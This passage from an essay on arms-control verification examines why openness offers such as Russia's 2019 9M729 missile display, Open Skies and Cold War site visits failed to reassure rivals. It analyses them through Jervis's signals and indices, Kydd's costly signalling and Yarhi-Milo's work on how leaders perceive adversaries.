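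The United States accused Russia of exploiting a loophole in the INF Treaty, which allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Coats, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, said Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher and then tested the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile one, so neither test would have looked illegal by itself.

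In January 2019, when the United States was about to suspend the INF Treaty, Russia offered to show American experts the missile in a "static display". Andrea Thompson, the American negotiator, refused because a static display would give no evidence of the missile's range, according to Seapower's *Russian Missile System Deployments Jeopardize U.S. Commitment to INF Treaty*. Russia held a display near Moscow for foreign military attachés anyway on January 23. *US Ready to Pull Out of Nuclear Forces Treaty with Russia* (2019) reported that a Russian general called it evidence of "increased transparency".

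The visitors saw a launcher and the missile's container, plus a diagram of the inside. The Russians said the 9M729 had the same engine and fuel load as an older, legal missile but a heavier warhead, which cut its range from 490 kilometers to 480. Under the treaty, a cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains that even watching a single flight would probably not be enough to establish this range, since a missile can turn, change altitude or stop early. Anyone trying to calculate it would also want to know the missile's fuel capacity and weight, which can't be seen from a closed container.

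Some experts thought Washington should have engaged with the offer. Podvig (2019), in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile*, argued that the briefing did contain new information, including a claim that every relevant test at the site between 2008 and 2014 had stayed under the limit. If the United States had tracked a longer flight, Podvig argued, it should have said exactly where the Russians were wrong. Brookings' *Russia denies it violates the INF Treaty. OK, show it* suggested a proper technical exhibition, citing the joint measurements of nuclear tests that had helped settle an earlier dispute.

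Those are fair criticisms, because outsiders could not judge the American case from what Washington had published. But the United States also had to protect its intelligence methods. According to Coats, the Russians kept asking for more information to find out how the United States had detected the violation. A more detailed public accusation might have helped Russia hide future violations.

The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) reports Ukrainian officials' claim that Russia had fired 9M729s at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025. A military source said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometers, 2.5 times the range Russia had claimed. Ukraine is not neutral, and Russia could have modified the missile since 2019. But Reuters saw photographs of debris marked 9M729 from a village more than 600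 kilometers from Russian territory, and independent analysts thought the parts looked consistent with that missile, so the American accusation was very probably correct.

### What each offer left unanswered

| Offer | What the rival wanted to know | What the offer could show | Main reason it failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Skies | Whether the Americans would use the photographs to plan an attack | Where forces and bases were | It favored the side that offered it |
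| 1969 renunciation | Whether secret work continued | That the government had announced an end to the program | Many Soviet officials already believed otherwise, and no announcement could change that |
| Shikhany | How much the Soviets had, and whether there were newer agents | What 19 older weapons looked like | Visitors suspected that the Soviets were holding things back |
| Biological site visits | Whether the military program had ended | What civilian institutes had done in the past | The most suspicious sites stayed closed |
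| 9M729 display | How far the missile could fly | The size of its container and launcher | It didn't address the question in dispute |

Most of the offers had more than one fault. A complete tour of Shikhany still wouldn't have revealed how many tons of chemical weapons were stored elsewhere. By 2019, even a much better exhibition of the 9M729 might not have saved the treaty, because the United States was demanding that Russia destroy all of the missiles and trusted its own flight data more than anything Russia chose to show.

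### Signals, indices and the trouble with choosing the evidence

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices, a distinction that explains much of why offers of openness were disbelieved. Signals are statements or actions, such as diplomatic notes, whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, and a dishonest government can send them as easily as an honest one. Indices are evidence that observers think is hard to fake because it is tied to a government's real abilities or intentions. Jervis also warned that a government can start to manipulate indices once it knows which ones its rival watches.

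When the host chooses the missile, the viewing angle and the closed container, a weapons display is closer to a signal than to an index, even though nobody can display a missile they don't have. The same is true of an inspection when the developer picks which of its data centers the inspector may see. In these cases, evidence that the host didn't choose, including Pasechnik's defection and the debris in Ukraine, was far more persuasive.

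The American deception operation is the clearest example of a manipulated index. Governments tend to trust stolen secrets more than speeches because the other side tried to keep the secrets hidden. Polyakov's false reports would have looked to Moscow like an index that contradicted Nixon's signal. Jervis's theory predicts that Moscow would believe the reports over the signal. The Soviets did believe in a hidden program, which fits that prediction, but they may have believed in it before they received the reports.

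### Did the offers cost enough?

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd argues that a state that sincerely wants peace can prove it with a costly signal. In a simplified version, suppose a hostile state would gain 3 by lulling its rival, while a sincere one would gain 5 from ending the arms race. Both would give up 1 to make a gesture, so that gesture would prove nothing, and neither would give up 6. Only the sincere state would give up 4. Kydd argues that Gorbachev's large troop cuts in Eastern Europe worked this way.

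By this test, several of the failures are unsurprising. Russia gave up almost nothing by displaying a closed container. The United States would have given up little under Open Skies, because its bases were already on maps, and it stood to gain a lot of intelligence. Nixon gave up more by renouncing biological weapons, but his advisers thought they added little for a country with nuclear weapons, so a suspicious observer could see the renunciation as a small sacrifice.

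The 1969 case also shows a gap in the theory, because a sacrifice reassures a rival only if the rival can see it. The United States destroyed its weapons, but Soviet officials who thought the program had continued in secret would have concluded that the Americans had given up nothing.

The visits to Pfizer are even harder for Kydd's theory to explain. They were expensive for the company and politically awkward for Washington, yet they reassured nobody. Kelly believed that Russia raised concerns about Western sites largely to deflect attention from its own. If he was right, Russia had no real fear for the visits to relieve.

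### Which evidence leaders notice

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) examines how British and American leaders and intelligence agencies judged their adversaries. She found that leaders relied heavily on vivid impressions, especially from personal meetings, and on evidence that fit their existing beliefs. Intelligence agencies mostly looked at military forces, which they had the expertise to count.

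Eisenhower behaved much as she would predict. He told his advisers that he had looked Khrushchev "directly in the eye", and he inferred from two short conversations that the Soviet delegates were divided. Alibek's change of mind after walking through derelict American buildings also fits her prediction, as do the agencies' responses to Shikhany and the 9M729, which focused on tonnage, test flights and the number of missile battalions.

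Khrushchev is a partial exception, and his case suggests that a rival may believe an offer is sincere but still find it too dangerous to accept. If Bohlen's record is accurate, Khrushchev left the meeting with a good impression of Eisenhower's sincerity and still refused. He could believe that Eisenhower meant well while doubting that the American air force, or the next president, would use the photographs only for peace.
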